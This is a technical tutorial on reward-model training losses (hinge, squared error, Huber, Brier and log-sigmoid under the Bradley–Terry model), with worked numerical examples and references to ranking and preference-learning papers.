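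Both candidates give every pair a gap of at least 1, so both have zero hinge loss. The norm penalty favours (0.8, 0.6), whose squared norm is 1, over (1, 1), whose squared norm is 2. No vector shorter than (0.8, 0.6) meets the margin. This vector equals 0.6 times the first feature difference plus 0.4 times the second, so any w that meets the margin on those two pairs satisfies w · (0.8, 0.6) ≥ 0.6 + 0.4 = 1. Since (0.8, 0.6) has length 1, w must have length at least 1.

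Pairs 1 and 2 are the support vectors. Deleting pair 3 leaves the solution unchanged, but deleting pair 1 changes it to about (0.09, 0.36), which gives clarity four times the weight of accuracy and would rank pair 1 wrongly. Increasing the margin from 1 to 10 changes the weights to (8, 6) and the gaps to 10, 10 and 36, in the same order as before.

This solution holds as long as C is at least 0.6. If C falls to 0.1, shortfalls are penalized less and the weights shrink to about (0.17, 0.25). The gaps for pairs 1 and 2 drop to 0.09 and 0.57. Pair 3 is now exactly at the margin, so it becomes a support vector too.

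The last layer of a reward model is also linear, so training it with the hinge loss and weight decay, with the rest of the network fixed, is equivalent to fitting a ranking SVM on the network's features. Collobert and Bengio prove a similar result for a classifier with one hidden layer when all its weights are trained together. At a minimum of the penalised hinge loss, the output layer is an SVM on the features the hidden layer has learned.

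### From search results to summaries

Max-margin ranking predates language models by two decades. In *Support Vector Learning for Ordinal Regression*, Herbrich, Graepel and Obermayer (1999) wanted to predict categories such as "irrelevant", "partially relevant" and "relevant", which have an order but no natural distances between them. They therefore compared pairs of objects from different categories, required a gap of 1 between their scores, and penalised both the shortfalls and the squared norm of the weights. In *Large Margin Rank Boundaries for Ordinal Regression* (1999), they contrast this approach with statistical methods, which assume a probability model for a hidden variable.

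Herbrich and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with five ranks, using 5 to 45 training examples. The method learned to order pairs much faster than an SVM that treated the ranks as unrelated classes. A regression SVM, which treated the ranks as numbers, did almost as well, but the true boundaries between ranks happened to suit its settings. On medical documents the pairwise method again beat the classifier, though this test used the results of a single search query.

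Joachims (2002), in *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data*, derived preference pairs from users' clicks. In one example, a user searched for "support vector machine" and clicked the first, third and seventh results. Joachims assumed that the user had read from the top and skipped the results in between. The user therefore preferred the third result to the second, and the seventh to the second, fourth, fifth and sixth, which gives five pairs. Clicks could not serve as absolute ratings. The average position of the clicked links was about 6 for each of three search methods that clearly differed in quality, because people click on the most promising links they see.

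Joachims ideally wanted to minimise the number of wrongly ordered pairs. This is intractable for linear scores, so the ranking SVM minimised an upper bound on that number, the total slack. The features described how well a document matched a query. In a controlled experiment with one group of users, the trained search engine outperformed Google after a couple of hundred training examples.

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from expert behaviour, used margins to compare whole policies. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) limited the norm of the reward weights to 1 and looked for the weights that gave the expert the widest margin over the alternatives. A ranking SVM makes the same trade-off in reverse, fixing the margin and minimising the norm. *Maximum Margin Planning* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich,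 2006) required larger margins over behaviour that differed more from the expert's.

In SLiC-HF, Zhao and colleagues applied the hinge to a language model's own probabilities. For a preferred summary y_w, a rejected summary y_l and a target text y_ref, the loss is

max(0, m − log P(y_w|x) + log P(y_l|x)) − λ log P(y_ref|x)

The last term penalises the model for making the target text unlikely. The target was either a human-written reference or the best of the model's own samples, and the choice made little difference. The margin of 1 has a direct meaning, unlike a margin on a reward score. It requires the preferred summary to be at least e (about 2.7) times as probable as the rejected one. A margin of 10 would require a factor of about 22,000.

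Zhao and colleagues used a reward model to form pairs from sampled summaries, then trained on them with the hinge loss. The win rate against the references was between 82% and 84%, compared with 63% for fine-tuning on the best samples alone. Given the reference and summaries from three models, people chose the SLiC-HF summary 73% of the time.

The comparison with reinforcement learning was closer. When a model that takes both summaries as input ranked the training pairs, raters preferred SLiC-HF to an existing model trained with reinforcement learning in 66% of comparisons. When an ordinary reward model ranked them, the figure was 56%, which was not a statistically significant lead. The SLiC-HF summaries were also slightly longer, and at equal lengths the two methods performed similarly. Zhao and colleagues did not try another pairwise loss in place of the hinge, so their results show that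 the hinge works well but not that it works better than the log-sigmoid.

One of their experiments also shows the limits of stopping at a fixed margin. When they trained directly on human-labelled summaries written by other models, the hinge loss fell as expected, but the model's summaries kept getting longer. A pair beyond the margin contributes no gradient, but this does not control what the model learns from pairs still inside the margin.

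### The same gap for near-ties and clear wins

A fixed margin requires the same score gap between two nearly identical answers as between a good answer and a bad one. Suppose one response reads "The president is Cyril Ramaphosa" and the other "Cyril Ramaphosa is the president", and a rater had to pick one. *Mind the Gap* notes that a continuous network can give such near-synonyms almost the same score, whatever its weights. The gap then stays below the margin, and the loss keeps pushing the two scores apart at full strength until training ends. According to *Mind the Gap*, this leads the model to learn differences that don't exist.

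One remedy is to give each pair its own margin. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a version of the SLiC loss in which the margin depends on the difference between the two responses' scores or ranks. With a margin of 0.5 per rating point, responses rated 9 and 4 would need a gap of 2.5, and responses rated 7 and 6 a gap of only 0.5. For pairs without ratings, *Mind the Gap* proposes a margin that grows with the distance in meaning between the responses. That helps with paraphrases, but distance in meaning doesn't always match difference in quality, since two answers may differ by one digit when only one is correct.

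Annotators can also grade their preferences. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that annotators for Meta's Llama 3 models chose between four levels, from "marginally better" to "significantly better". The developers merged the top two levels and discarded the other pairs. The paper instead turns each level into a number between 0 and 1. "Slightly better", for example, becomes 0.75, meaning that 75% of people would prefer that response. The paper's theory covers losses that are linear in this number, including a version of the hinge.

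For the hinge, however, such a label does not reduce the target gap. With m = 1 and a label of 0.75, the loss is

0.75 · max(0, 1 − Δ) + 0.25 · max(0, 1 + Δ)

The slope is −0.5 for gaps between −1 and 1 and +0.25 for gaps above 1, so the minimum is still at a gap of 1. The grade changes the steepness of the loss but not the location of its minimum, so a developer who wants a smaller gap for a slight preference has to reduce the margin itself.

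For the same reason, preference probabilities can't be recovered from the scores. The best gap for a pair on its own is m whether 60% or 95% of raters prefer the response. Some gaps end up larger, like the 3.6 for pair 3 in the ranking SVM example, but that gap came from the weights the other two pairs required, not from how many raters agreed. The missing strength of preference mainly affects reinforcement learning, but when raters disagree and several pairs share the same responses, the scores can even put the responses in the wrong order.

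### Squaring the hinge

The squared hinge, max(0, m − Δ)², has a slope of −2(m − Δ) below the margin and 0 above it. Because the slope reaches zero gradually at Δ = m, this loss doesn't have the hinge's kink. Tang and colleagues call it the truncated quadratic and list it among the classification losses that had no counterpart yet in direct training on preferences. The table compares its slopes with those of the other losses, using a margin or target of 1.

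| Loss | Slope at Δ = −6 | Δ = −2 | Δ = 0.9 | Δ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Squared hinge | −14 | −6 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Squared | −14 | −6 | −0.2 | +4 |
| Log-sigmoid | −1.00 | −0.88 | −0.29 | −0.05 |

Squaring the hinge shrinks the gradient on pairs that have almost reached the margin. It also removes the fixed target for disputed pairs, so the best gap for a pair on its own rises from zero when raters are evenly split to m when they all agree. But the slope is no longer bounded. A pair with a gap of −6 has a gradient 14 times as large as under the plain hinge, which speeds up the correction if the model is wrong but gives the pair far too much influence if the label is wrong.

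*Mind the Gap* nevertheless favours steep losses of this kind. It proves that hinge losses raised to a higher power offer better guarantees on the ranking error than the log-sigmoid when a model has limited capacity to meet the margin. This is because a misranked pair has a squared hinge loss of at least m², so for margins above 1 a given average loss allows fewer ranking errors. The guarantee covers how well a low loss limits ranking errors under the label distribution, but individual bad labels in a finite dataset can still influence the model.

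Below the margin, the squared hinge and the squared loss are identical. Only the squared loss also penalises gaps above it.

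## Squared error: fitting rewards to numerical targets

In cedricvidal's forum thread, Aditya gave two reasons against mean squared error (MSE). It depends on the scale of the scores, which preference data may not fix, and it penalises large errors heavily. How far either objection holds depends on what the error measures. A squared error needs a target number, and a recorded choice doesn't contain one. There are three common ways to supply it:

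| Quantity fitted | Loss | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Score of one response | (r(x, y) − z)² | A human rating z |
| Gap between two scores | (Δ − m)² | A fixed or measured gap m |
| Predicted preference probability | (1 − σ(Δ))² | 1, because the preferred response won |

### Fitting a rating

If people rate each response, a reward model can learn the ratings directly. Its scores then have an absolute level as well as an order, so in principle a 7 means the same on every prompt. A loss that depends only on Δ can't provide that. But the model also learns how each rater uses the scale. Suppose a generous rater would give the Ramaphosa answer 9 and the Zuma answer 6, while a harsh rater would give them 5 and 2. Both prefer the Ramaphosa answer by three points. But if the harsh rater scores only the Ramaphosa answer and the generous rater scores only the Zuma answer, the targets are 5 and 6, and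 a model that fits them perfectly wrongly ranks the Zuma answer higher.

The loss also penalizes errors that don't affect the ranking. With ratings of 9 and 6, a model that outputs 12 and 9 has the right order and even the right gap, but its squared errors add up to 18. A model that outputs 7.4 and 7.6 has the wrong order, but its squared errors add up to only 5.1. Small enough score errors do guarantee accurate preference probabilities. Because the sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4, if every score is within ε of its true value, every predicted preference probability is within ε/2 of its own. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a bound of this kind to connect rating errors with preference errors.

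Even ratings without human error can be hard to fit. Christiano and colleagues replaced the human with a program that knew the true reward. They trained reward models either on the program's comparisons or, with squared error, on the true total reward of each clip. In simulated robotics tasks with 700 labels, predicting comparisons worked much better, probably because the rewards varied widely in scale, which complicated the regression. In Atari games they clipped the rewards, so the model effectively had to predict only their sign, and neither method was consistently better. Clipping would not have suited the robotics tasks, where training depended on the relative size of the rewards. These results support Aditya's first objection, at least for absolute targets.

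Ratings are also scarcer than choices, so Zhang and colleagues trained one network with two outputs. One output learned pairwise choices with the log-sigmoid loss, and the other learned ratings of attributes such as correctness and verbosity with squared error. They used 40,000 preference pairs and 20,000 human-rated examples. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the ratings alone scored 66.0, while the rating output of the joint model scored 79.9. Adding the ratings also raised the pairwise output of a 2-billion-parameter model from 64.2 to 71.0. These gains show that ratings and choices complement each other, but they don't show that either loss is better, because the joint models had more data than either baseline.

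### Fitting a gap

The squared loss (Δ − m)² depends only on the gap Δ between the two scores, so adding a constant to both doesn't change it. If the target m is the difference between two ratings by the same person, any constant tendency of that person to rate high or low also cancels. The loss still fixes the unit of reward, because it penalises gaps that are too large. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2024) calls it margin MSE and describes it as making the preferred response's reward exceed the other's by a specified margin. That description fits the hinge loss better. With m = 1, a correctly ranked pair with a gap of 5 has a slope of +8, which pushes the gap down. This push is stronger than the upward push on a misranked pair with a gap of −2, where the slope is −6.

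For the three pairs used earlier, with gaps of −2, 0.1 and 6, the squared losses are 9, 0.81 and 25. The third pair, which the model ranks correctly by the widest margin, contributes 72% of the total. Dividing every score by 10 cuts the average loss from 11.6 to 0.86, but the first pair stays misranked. A large drop in training loss can therefore come from rescaling the scores alone.

As with the hinge loss, the size of m matters little if the network can rescale its scores freely. But using the same m for every pair can keep the loss above zero even when the model ranks every response correctly. Suppose raters prefer response A to B, B to C, and A to C. The first two score gaps must add up to the third, so they can't all equal m. If m = 1, the best fit sets them to 2/3, 2/3 and 4/3.

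A reward model can fit measured targets exactly when they are consistent with one another. For example, if raters put A one point above B and B one point above C, they should put A two points above C. If the model predicts a gap of 5 where raters measured a gap of 1, that is a real error, because reinforcement learning would exaggerate the difference between the responses.

*Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) lists four ways to turn ratings into targets. In the table's example, eight of ten raters give the Ramaphosa answer 8 and the Zuma answer 4, and the other two give the reverse.

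| Target for the gap | Value | Change of rating scale that leaves it the same |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference in ratings | 2.4 | Adding a constant |
| Average log-ratio of ratings | 0.42 | Multiplying by a constant |
| Difference between the shares preferring each answer | 0.6 | Any change that keeps the order |
| Log-odds of the preference | 1.39 | Any change that keeps the order |

The last two targets require several choices per pair but no ratings. With a single choice, the difference in shares is always 1 and the log-odds are infinite. Most preference datasets have one label per pair, so developers who train on them with squared error usually use a fixed target.

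IPO, the method that trains a policy directly with squared error, has a fixed target of this kind. Its loss is

[log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) − 1/(2τ)]²

where τ is the weight of the KL penalty, written β earlier. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues derive it from an objective that rewards a policy for its probability of winning a comparison. In their derivation, every recorded choice enters the loss twice, once in each order. The target is 1/τ with the winner first and 0 with the loser first, so the best compromise lies halfway, at 1/(2τ). If τ is 0.1, the target is 5, and the policy should raise the odds of the preferred response against the other to e⁵, or about 148, times what they were under the reference model. Tang and colleagues write the same loss with a target of 1 for the scaled log-ratio, which only changes the meaning of β.

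The penalty on large gaps is deliberate here. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains that the square keeps the policy's log-ratios from straying too far from the reference model's. But all pairs share one target, and *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* points out that ranking every pair correctly requires a target large enough to overcome the reference model's worst misranking. If the reference model makes a rejected response 200 times as likely as the preferred one, a target that raises the preferred response's relative likelihood by a factor of 148 is too small. A separate reward model doesn't have this problem, because its gap is not measured from a reference model.

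*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) compares IPO's uniform target, which is 1/2 in units of the implicit reward, with the gaps that a separate reward model assigns. IPO amplifies the training signal for pairs whose assigned gap is smaller than the target and damps it for pairs with a larger gap. A developer could instead use an existing reward model's gaps as the targets for a new one. The size of each target would then provide information about that pair, though the new model would also learn the old one's mistakes.

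Knowing the reward's scale is somewhat helpful in reinforcement learning, but developers can also set the scale after training. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) describes a reward model whose scale was arbitrary because it was trained only on comparisons. The researchers rescaled its outputs every 100,000 steps to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05, because deep reinforcement learning is very sensitive to the reward scale. Rescaling corrects the overall scale, but not the distortion caused by giving near-ties and clear wins the same target.

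### Least-squares ranking

Squared error has a long record in ranking, partly because it is easy to compute. The method of Jiang and colleagues, known as HodgeRank, ranks items such as films from incomplete data. In the dataset that Netflix released for its prediction contest, 99% of the possible ratings were missing. HodgeRank gives each item i a score s_i and minimises

Σ w_ij (s_i − s_j − Y_ij)²

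where Y_ij is the average measured lead of item i over item j and w_ij is the number of voters who compared them. Setting the derivative to zero gives one linear equation per item:

Σ_j w_ij (s_i − s_j) = Σ_j w_ij Y_ij

In words, an item's average lead in score over its opponents must equal its average measured lead over them. If comparisons link all the items, directly or through others, the equations determine every score up to a shared constant. Because the equations use averages, being compared more often does not in itself raise an item's score. In the earlier example, one response won 60 of 100 comparisons and another won 9 of 10. The linear loss with a penalty on the scores ranked the first response higher. If both faced the same opponent, and each win counts as +1 and each loss as −1, least squares scores the first response 0.2 above that opponent and the second 0.8 above it, so the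 second ranks higher.

The error that remains after the fit also shows how well a single set of scores can represent the preferences. If voters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can agree with all three choices. With targets of 1, the best fit gives all three items the same score, and the squared errors sum to 3, compared with 1/3 for the consistent order above. Jiang and colleagues use the remaining error as a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking, and split it into small local cycles and larger global ones. Many local cycles suggest that the order of closely ranked items is unreliable, even if the broad ranking is sound.

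Linear reward models have a closed-form solution as well. In the earlier ranking SVM example, the preferred responses led by (2, −1), (−1, 3) and (3, 2) on accuracy and clarity. With a target gap of 1, least squares requires

14w₁ + w₂ = 4 and w₁ + 14w₂ = 4

The solution is about 0.27 for both weights, which gives gaps of 0.27, 0.53 and 1.33 and ranks all three pairs correctly. The ranking SVM's weights, (0.8, 0.6), would give gaps of exactly 1, the target, on the first two pairs, but 3.6 on the third. The squared error from overshooting on the third pair is larger than the error from falling short on the other two. Least squares therefore reduces the gaps on the two closer pairs to bring the gap for the clearest win down towards 1.

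A neural reward model has no closed-form least-squares solution, except for its last layer if the rest of the network is fixed. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove a related result for IPO. If the policy has a separate adjustable number for every response, the loss is quadratic in those numbers and has a single best policy, provided that the comparisons cover the same responses as the reference model. A language model's weights each affect many responses, so training one with IPO can still settle on a worse solution.

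The Gauss–Markov theorem is another argument for least squares. If the errors in the measured leads are independent, average zero and have the same variance, least squares has the lowest variance of any unbiased linear estimate of the scores. *Robust Statistical Ranking* (Xu, Xiong and colleagues, 2014) cites the theorem for paired comparisons. Single choices don't meet the equal-variance condition. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, the variance is 4p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a win. This is 1 when raters are evenly split and 0.36 when nine in ten agree.

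### The weight of one wrong label

Xu and colleagues warn that HodgeRank may be fragile when the data contain outliers, for instance because tired crowdworkers start answering at random. The table shows how strongly different losses respond to a pair that the model ranks against its label. The hinge margin and the squared-error target are both 1.

| Loss | Slope at Δ = −5 | Δ = −2 | Δ = 0.5 | Δ = 5 |
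|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error on the gap | −12 | −6 | −1 | +8 |
| The same, with slope capped at 2 (Huber) | −2 | −2 | −1 | +2 |
| Squared error on the probability | −0.013 | −0.18 | −0.18 | −0.0001 |
| Hinge | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Log-sigmoid | −0.99 | −0.88 | −0.38 | −0.007 |

If the pair at a gap of −5 is mislabelled, its slope under squared error on the gap equals the combined slope of 12 correctly labelled pairs at 0.5. Under the log-sigmoid loss it equals the combined slope of fewer than three such pairs, and under the hinge loss the slope of one. The squared-error slope also has no limit. At a gap of −20 it is −42, so the mislabelled pairs that a good model is most confident about do the most damage.

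Aditya's second objection is therefore right about this version, but wrong labels are only part of the problem. For example, a reward model might have one weight, which multiplies the number of correct facts in a response. If the preferred response has one more correct fact than the other in each of 20 preference pairs, and the target gap is 1, the best weight is 1. Adding a pair in which one response has 10 more correct facts lowers the best weight to 0.08 if that pair's label is wrong and to 0.25 if it is right. The weight falls even with the right label because a weight of 1 would give the pair a gap of 10 instead of 1. Most of the drop with a wrong label therefore comes from using the same target for every pair, which makes a clear win look like an outlier. The hinge loss with a margin of 1 keeps the weight at 1 in either case, if the developer chooses the smallest weight that minimises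 the loss.

Measured targets can be outliers themselves. Suppose nine of ten raters score the Ramaphosa answer 10 points higher on a scale of 100, and the tenth mistakenly gives it 0 and the other answer 100. The average difference is −1, so the squared-error fit ranks the other answer higher. One remedy is to clip the differences to 20 points in either direction before training, which raises the average to +7. Jiang and colleagues describe another, minimising the absolute error instead of its square. The best gap for the pair is then the median difference, 10, which the faulty entry does not change.

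Clipping the targets doesn't help when the target is always 1 and the model's own gap is extreme. Clipping the gradient of a whole batch, a common safeguard in neural network training, doesn't solve this either. It shrinks every pair's contribution by the same factor, so the outlier still dominates the direction of the update. The cap has to apply to each pair separately, which is what the Huber loss does. For an error e = Δ − m and a threshold λ, Xu and colleagues give it as

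e²/2 if |e| ≤ λ, and λ|e| − λ²/2 otherwise

The Huber loss treats small errors as ordinary noise and squares them, but grows linearly beyond the threshold. In the table, which uses twice this formula with λ = 1, the mislabelled pair at −5 counts as much as two ordinary pairs instead of 12. The push against the correctly ranked pair at 5 falls from 8 to 2 but does not disappear, because the Huber loss keeps the same target.

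Xu and colleagues prove that the Huber fit is the same as giving each comparison its own adjustable correction and penalising the size of the corrections. Comparisons with a nonzero correction are the suspected outliers. *Exploring Outliers in Crowdsourced Ranking for QoE* (2017) reports that the resulting scores are always biased, and that computing the fit over a range of thresholds to identify the worst outliers takes a lot of computation. *Fast Adaptive Algorithm for Robust Evaluation of Quality of Experience* (2014) instead describes removing the suspected outliers and refitting ordinary least squares to the rest. An iterative version of this method also estimates the number of outliers.

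These methods come from studies that rank a limited set of items, such as videos, from many comparisons of each. When each pair has only one label, a large error may mean that the label is wrong or that the comparison is hard and the model hasn't learned it yet. Removing such pairs could discard the examples the model most needs, whereas with the Huber loss, the model still learns from them.

### Fitting the probability

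The third version applies the sigmoid before squaring. The model treats σ(Δ) as the probability that the preferred response wins, and the loss is the squared distance between that probability and 1. Forecasters know this measure as the Brier score. No target gap is needed, and the loss on a pair can never exceed 1. Its slope is

−2 · σ(Δ) · (1 − σ(Δ))²

The slope is always negative, so this loss never shrinks the score gap of a correctly ranked pair. The sigmoid sets the unit of the scores, but the loss doesn't penalize a large gap on a clear win. Neither of Aditya's objections applies well to this version, and it has the opposite fault on outliers.

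Like the sigmoid loss, squared error on the probability levels off for badly misranked pairs. At a gap of −5 its slope is −0.013, less than a tenth of the slope at a gap of 0.5. Suppose such a pair is correctly labeled and gradient descent adjusts its two scores directly, with the step size of 0.1 used earlier. Correcting the order takes 4 steps with squared error on the gap and a target of 1, about 30 with the log-sigmoid, and more than 400 with squared error on the probability. The flat region also makes the loss non-convex. The slope is steepest, at about −0.30, when the gap is −0.69, and weakens as the gap falls further. A new reward model with gaps near zero starts outside the flattest part, but a pair can move into it later if updates for other pairs push its gap far down.

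If the label is wrong, ignoring the pair is the better response. Masnadi-Shirazi and Vasconcelos, in *On the Design of Loss Functions for Classification*, propose almost the same function as a defence against outliers. Their Savage loss, evaluated at half the gap, equals the squared error on the probability. They built it into a boosting algorithm, which combines many weak classifiers into a strong one, and tested it on ten small datasets with varying amounts of contamination. Their algorithm was less sensitive to outliers than three established boosting algorithms, including one based on the logistic loss. Tang and colleagues list the Savage loss, along with the squared hinge, among the losses not yet used to train policies directly on preferences.

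Masnadi-Shirazi and Vasconcelos also argue that a loss should be judged by the lowest expected loss a model can reach at each preference probability p, and that convexity is unimportant. This loss meets their criterion, and its expected value is lowest when the model predicts p, as with the log-sigmoid. But their argument doesn't address how long gradient descent takes to reach that minimum from a bad start. Replacing the square with a logarithm keeps the same best prediction and removes the flat region. The loss −log σ(Δ) has a slope of −0.99 at a gap of −5, and the slope never goes beyond −1, however wrong the ranking is.

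## The log-sigmoid loss and the Bradley–Terry model

The log-sigmoid loss comes from a statistical model of how people choose between two things. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952 for experiments in which people compare two samples, for example by taste, and name the better one. The model gives every item i a positive strength π_i and assumes that

P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j)

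An item four times as strong as another therefore wins four out of five comparisons between them. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had proposed the same formula for chess in 1929.

In *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley (1982) fits the model to a taste test with 372 comparisons of four variants of a product. The second variant beat the first in 112 of 140 comparisons. The fitted strengths are 0.519 for the second and 0.108 for the first, which predict 116 wins. Nobody compared the third variant with the fourth, but both were compared with the first two, so the model can still predict that the third would beat the fourth 62% of the time.

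Four items form six pairs, and the model describes all six with three free parameters, so it could easily have failed to fit. Bradley's test gave no reason to doubt the model here. In Bradley's experience, the model usually fits data from food technology and consumer testing, and when it doesn't, one item often has a characteristic that the others lack.

### From strengths to the sigmoid

Strengths must be positive, but a neural network's output can be any number. The usual solution is to make the score r the logarithm of the strength, so that π = e^r. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(r_i) then gives

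P(i beats j) = e^(r_i) / (e^(r_i) + e^(r_j)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_i − r_j))) = σ(r_i − r_j)

In the taste test, the second variant scores 1.57 higher than the first, and σ(1.57) is 0.83. For a preference pair, the model gives the recorded choice a probability of σ(Δ).

The sigmoid also follows from a theory of noisy judgement. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone assumed that each item produces a sensation that varies around a fixed level, and that people choose the item with the stronger sensation. He modelled the variation with a normal distribution. If the difference between the two sensations instead follows the logistic distribution, which has heavier tails, the result is the Bradley–Terry model. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) applies the same idea to reward models by giving each response a random quality score. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry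 model* (2023) adds that, under plausible constraints, Bradley–Terry is the simplest model of pairwise comparisons by one explicit measure. However, Bradley reports that the normal and logistic versions give very similar results in applications.

### From recorded choices to a loss

For the three pairs used earlier, with gaps of −2, 0.1 and 6, the model assigns probabilities of 0.12, 0.525 and 0.998 to the recorded choices. If the choices are independent, the probability of all three is the product, about 0.06. This is the likelihood of the data, and maximum likelihood training means finding the scores that make it as large as possible.

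With tens of thousands of pairs, the product would be too small for a computer to represent. Taking the logarithm turns it into a sum without moving the maximum, and a minus sign turns the maximum into a minimum:

−log(0.12 × 0.525 × 0.998) = 2.13 + 0.64 + 0.002 = 2.77

Each pair contributes

−log σ(Δ) = log(1 + e^(−Δ))

which is the log-sigmoid loss. The sum also lets training proceed in small batches, since each pair has its own term.

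Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the logarithm has to come before the averaging, because maximising the average probability is a different objective. Suppose one model gives two recorded choices probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and another gives them 0.99 and 0.05. The second model has the higher average, 0.52 against 0.50, but its likelihood is only a fifth as large, because the likelihood penalises the 0.05 much more heavily than the average does.

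### The missing minus sign

Learners often meet this loss without its minus sign, as cedricvidal did on a course slide. Another user in cedricvidal's thread traced the slide to a diagram in an OpenAI paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), that did not match the paper's own formula. The current version of the formula has the minus sign, but a learner in a second thread, *Is it a typo in the loss function of Reward model*, found the formula itself without it. *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022) also omits the minus sign. *The Alignment Ceiling* (2023) instead swaps the two scores, giving the loss as log(1 + e^(r_chosen − r_rejected)).

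The expression log σ(Δ) should be maximised, because minimising it trains the model to score rejected answers above preferred ones. In the first example, where the preferred answer scored 0.3 and the rejected one 0.8, a step would move the scores to 0.24 and 0.86. The loss would be negative and fall without limit as Δ became more negative. The mistake in *The Alignment Ceiling* would be harder to notice during training, because that loss stays positive and falls towards zero, as a correct loss would. Both mistakes show up in pairwise accuracy, which drops below 50%.

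### From taste tests to language models

Bradley and Terry estimated a separate strength for each item from many comparisons. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, note that chatbot leaderboards still work this way. One leaderboard compared 130 language models more than 1.7 million times, so each took part in over 26,000 comparisons on average. In preference data for reward models, a response typically appears in only one comparison. Estimates of a separate strength for each response would be very unreliable, and they would not help to score a new response.

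Statisticians solved this problem in the 1970s by calculating each item's score from its features. If the score is linear in the features, the Bradley–Terry model becomes logistic regression on the difference between the two items' features. A reward model calculates the score with a neural network instead of a linear function.

Burges, Shaked and colleagues (2005), in *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent*, took this step at Microsoft with a ranking method called RankNet. They passed two search results through the same network and showed how to train it by backpropagation on the difference between its outputs. On artificial data with a nonlinear ranking rule, the network ordered 97.7% of test pairs correctly, compared with 90.1% for a linear model. RankNet also accepts a target probability p̄ instead of a single winner:

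−p̄ · log σ(Δ) − (1 − p̄) · log σ(−Δ)

For a tie, p̄ is 0.5, and the loss is lowest when the two scores are equal. In one test, however, training on ties made little difference.

Christiano and colleagues applied the loss to deep reinforcement learning in 2017. Their network gave a reward to each moment of a video clip, and the clip's score was the sum of these rewards. One choice between two clips therefore trained the rewards for every moment in both. The researchers recorded a tie as half a win for each clip and discarded pairs that people could not compare.

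Stiennon and colleagues used the log-sigmoid loss to train reward models for summaries, using people's choices from a dataset of 64,832 comparisons. They describe the reward model as predicting the log-odds that people will judge one summary better than another.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the InstructGPT paper, extended the method from summaries to general instructions and changed how the loss handles related pairs. Labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairs. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data, because each response appeared in several highly correlated comparisons. Putting all the pairs from a prompt in the same batch and averaging their losses stopped the overfitting. It also saved computation,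 since nine forward passes are enough to calculate all 36 reward differences. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that without the averaging, prompts with more responses would dominate the loss.

Sun and colleagues argue that the Bradley–Terry model is not necessary, because a reward model only has to rank responses correctly. A correct ranking is enough for best-of-N selection but not for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

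### The slope as a probability

Differentiating the loss with respect to the gap gives

−e^(−Δ) / (1 + e^(−Δ)) = −σ(−Δ) = −(1 − σ(Δ))

The size of the slope is the probability the model gives the answer the rater rejected. At a gap of −0.5, the model gives the Zuma answer a 62% chance of winning, so the slope is −0.62. At a gap of 3, that chance is 5% and the slope is −0.05. Training therefore corrects the model on each pair in proportion to how far its prediction was from the rater's choice.

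The sigmoid and the logarithm have separate roles. The sigmoid turns a gap of any size into a probability. A developer could stop there and minimise 1 − σ(Δ), which is the sigmoid loss described earlier. Its slope is

−σ(Δ) · σ(−Δ)

Without the logarithm, the loss −σ(Δ) has slope −σ(Δ)σ(−Δ). On a badly misranked pair, σ(−Δ) is near 1 but σ(Δ) is near 0, so the slope is also near 0 and training barely corrects the error. At a gap of Δ = −5, the slope is only −0.0066. Taking the logarithm divides the slope by σ(Δ), which makes it −0.993 at the same gap, about 150 times as steep.

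Changes in a logarithm depend on ratios, so doubling the probability of a recorded choice lowers the log-sigmoid loss by 0.69, whether it rises from 0.1% to 0.2% or from 50% to 100%. The sigmoid loss falls by only 0.001 when the probability rises from 0.1% to 0.2%.

Squared error on a probability damps the gradient when the predicted probability is close to 0 or 1. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, regards this damping as a safeguard against overconfidence that the logarithmic loss lacks, but the damping also weakens the correction of confident mistakes.

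Christiano and colleagues assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, because people make some mistakes however obvious the better clip is. The probability of the recorded choice is then 0.05 + 0.9σ(Δ), and the slope of the loss changes from −0.88 to −0.60 at a gap of −2 and from −0.99 to −0.11 at a gap of −5. A moderately misranked pair still gets a strong correction, but an extremely misranked pair gets a much weaker one, because its label is probably a mistake.

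Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) show in *When Distance Distracts* that the size of the update depends on both the slope and how far apart the two responses are in the network's internal representation. For the final layer, the gradient is exactly the slope times the difference between the two representations. A correct program and a copy with one error may have almost the same representation, so the pair produces a small update even when the model ranks it wrongly. On RewardBench, reasoning pairs had the smallest gradients on average.

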